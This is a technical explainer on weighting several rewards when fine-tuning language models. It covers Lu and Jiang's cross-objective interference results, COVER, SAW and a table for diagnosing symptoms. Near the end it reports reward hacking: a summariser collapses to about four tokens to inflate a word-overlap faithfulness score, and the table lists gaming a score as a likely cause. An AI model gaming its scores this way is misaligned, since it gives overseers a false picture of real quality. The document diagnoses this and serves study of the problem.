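Lu and Jiang call it cross-objective interference when training improves some scores while others get worse. In their main experiments, language models solved problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and earned three rewards of 0 or 1:

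- **Accuracy:** whether the final answer is correct.
- **Conciseness:** whether the response is shorter than the average response so far in training.
- **Clarity:** whether the response marks its final answer and shows its steps, for example with a numbered list or words such as "first" and "then".

The experiments compared nine algorithms. Five combine the rewards: an ordinary weighted sum, dynamic reward weighting, a Lagrangian method, a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function, and PAMA. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine gradients, the directions of parameter change that would improve each reward fastest.

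They define interference as a score falling from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range, while another score improves after that peak. They ran the nine algorithms and their own method, COVER, on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and the score that fell was always accuracy. Of these runs, 18 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was the ordinary weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B.

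The same difference appeared in larger models. Under dynamic weighting, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. The gradients for the different rewards mostly did not oppose each other, so the standard check for conflict would have missed the problem.

Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone to see whether accuracy would have fallen anyway. "Drop" is how far accuracy fell from its peak.

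| Rewards in training | Final accuracy | Drop | Clarity | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Most of the drop under equal weights therefore came from training on the rewards together, but this doesn't show that the model ended up below the Pareto front. It was clearer than the model trained for accuracy alone, and its responses were less than a quarter as long. On the reported scores, its equally weighted reward was 0.77, against 0.68 for the accuracy-only model. Someone who valued the three qualities equally should prefer it, but most people checking a maths answer would not, which suggests that equal weights describe their preferences poorly.

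Comparisons between runs are less certain for conciseness because each run's score uses its own moving average. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, putting more weight on helpfulness led to longer answers but a higher conciseness score (0.957 against 0.904). A fixed length scale would avoid this problem.

Some results look more like training failures than effects of the weights. Three runs of Qwen2.5-7B with equal weights had an average final accuracy of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The weights were the same in each run, so they can't easily explain such different outcomes.

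The covariance only partly predicted which scores would fall. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of training prompts, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law describes only one step. However, if every step were small and every covariance positive, accuracy would rise at every step, so the real updates must differ from the idealised ones. This may be because all prompts share the same parameters, so learning to shorten one answer can spoil another.

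### COVER and the user's weights

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, raises a reward's weight when its covariance is too low. At each step, it estimates the covariance between each reward and the size of the push that training gives each answer. It then smooths this estimate over time to get c̄_k, compares it with a target c*_k, and updates the weight:

w_k ← w_k · exp(η_w · max(0, c*_k − c̄_k))

where η_w sets how fast the weights change. If every covariance is at or above its target, the weights stay the same. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 with different targets for accuracy, averaged over three runs.

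| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, equal weights | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

With a target of 0.40, accuracy rose by 0.077 but conciseness fell by 0.100. A user who weights the objectives equally would be slightly worse off unless clarity made up the difference, and clarity had almost no room to improve. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects a declining score but reduces conciseness, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

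COVER could not reach targets of 0.20 or above, so it raised accuracy's weight at every step, much like a schedule that gradually increases that weight. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights equal to its average weights. COVER followed instructions better (0.714 against 0.676) but was less helpful (0.729 against 0.764), so the timing of the weight changes seems to matter.

COVER also does not reliably prevent sudden collapses. On XSum, a news summarisation dataset, the share of the reference summary covered by the model's summaries fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but with a target of 0.20 it was only 0.28.

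The egg example shows what could happen to a user with unequal weights. The cook has u = 0.9 and should get A. With the uniform policy, accuracy has a negative covariance at these weights, so a controller like COVER would raise the weight on accuracy. The covariance reaches zero only when u falls to about 0.46. At those weights the best answer is B, which is worth 0.62 to the cook, while A is worth 0.85. The controller would have prevented a fall in accuracy that the cook was willing to accept.

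### Why the models differ

The covariance law doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 behaved so differently under the same procedure. For this, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If V is the average weighted reward and V* its best value, the condition is

½ ‖gradient of V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V)

for some positive μ. It means that the gradient can be small only when the model is close to the best value. With a large μ, training makes steady progress. With a small μ, it can nearly stall far from the optimum, perhaps at a policy that does well on the easy rewards.

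According to their analysis, μ is small if the model rarely produces the best answer, if the best answer has a low weighted reward, or if the updates from different tokens cancel out. Suppose B is the best answer, but a model gives it only 1% of the time and gives A and C equally often otherwise. With equal weights, the gradient towards A is about 21 times as large as the gradient towards B. Training would first move the model to A, and learning to give B would take much longer.

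This is a plausible explanation, but Lu and Jiang did not measure μ for the Qwen models because calculating it takes too much computation. An approximate method based on the theory did not bring the improvement they had hoped for. Even with a large μ, the weighted reward can rise while an individual score, such as accuracy, falls.

### SAW and other changing weights

SAW, by He and colleagues (a different team from the developers of MOC), shifts weight towards rewards that still vary between answers. At each step, it calculates each reward's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and sets the weights in proportion to these values. This reduces the noise from nearly mastered rewards, which is also a problem in GDPO.

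For a batch with A, B and C once each, the coefficients are 0.51 for conciseness and 0.32 for accuracy, so SAW gives conciseness 61% of the weight. This is above the threshold of 4/7 (57%), so A has the highest weighted reward, although a user with equal weights should get B. If the model then gave mostly A and sometimes B, accuracy would have the higher coefficient and SAW would favour B again. The trade-off that SAW optimises depends on what the model currently writes.

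Each objective's share of the weight also depends on where each score's zero is. Adding 1 to every conciseness score would cut the share for conciseness from 61% to 36%. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which matters most for reward models with no natural zero.

In experiments, adding SAW to GRPO raised the quality of summaries from 8.71 to 9.15 out of 10 and their conciseness from 9.49 to 9.65. Since both scores rose, the result is better for any weights on the two. The gains on tool calling were smaller, between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, compared with 159% to 189% for a method that computes a gradient for each reward.

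A developer can include a user's priorities by multiplying them by SAW's weights, but the user's exchange rate still changes from step to step unless the coefficients of variation are equal. The experiments gave both rewards equal priority, so they don't show how well SAW serves a user with u = 0.9.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a method that leaves the user's weights alone. It multiplies the reward by

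0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the gain in hypervolume over the best results so far. If all the answers in a batch get the same multiplier, their ranking doesn't change, and the effect is like temporarily lowering or raising β.

Changing the weights during training can still serve the user's stated trade-off if the final model does better under the original weights w than a model trained on w throughout. The developer can check this by using w to compute the weighted reward of both models.

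### From symptom to likely cause

The checks below start with the scores, because every later check relies on them.

| Symptom | What to check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise, but people or unseen reward models find no improvement | Read the highest-scoring answers | The model is gaming a score |
| One quality wins at almost every weighting | Compare how widely each score varies | The scores have different scales |
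| Changing the weights barely changes the answers | Train a separate model for each end of the simplex | If these models also agree, the dimensions hardly conflict or β is too large; otherwise the conditioned model is ignoring its weights |
| Raising u lowers conciseness minus accuracy | Repeat the test with more answers | If the result persists, training has not found the best policy for at least one weighting |
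| A model trained for other weights does better at the requested weights | Compare the two at the same β, including the penalty | Too little training at the requested weights |
| A score and the weighted reward both fall | Run the training again with a smaller step size | Unstable training |
| A score falls while the weighted reward rises | Ask users to compare old and new answers | If they prefer the new ones, the trade-off is working; otherwise the weights are wrong, a dimension is missing, or a weighted sum does not fit the preference |

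The collapse on XSum shows why the order matters. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage fell to 0.05. The equally weighted reward still went up because the faithfulness score rose from about 0.16 to 0.79. That score only measured how much of a summary's wording matched the reference, so a few matching words were enough for a high score. The scores alone might look like a trade-off that users had asked for, but the first check would have found the problem. The remedy is a better faithfulness score, not a larger weight on coverage.
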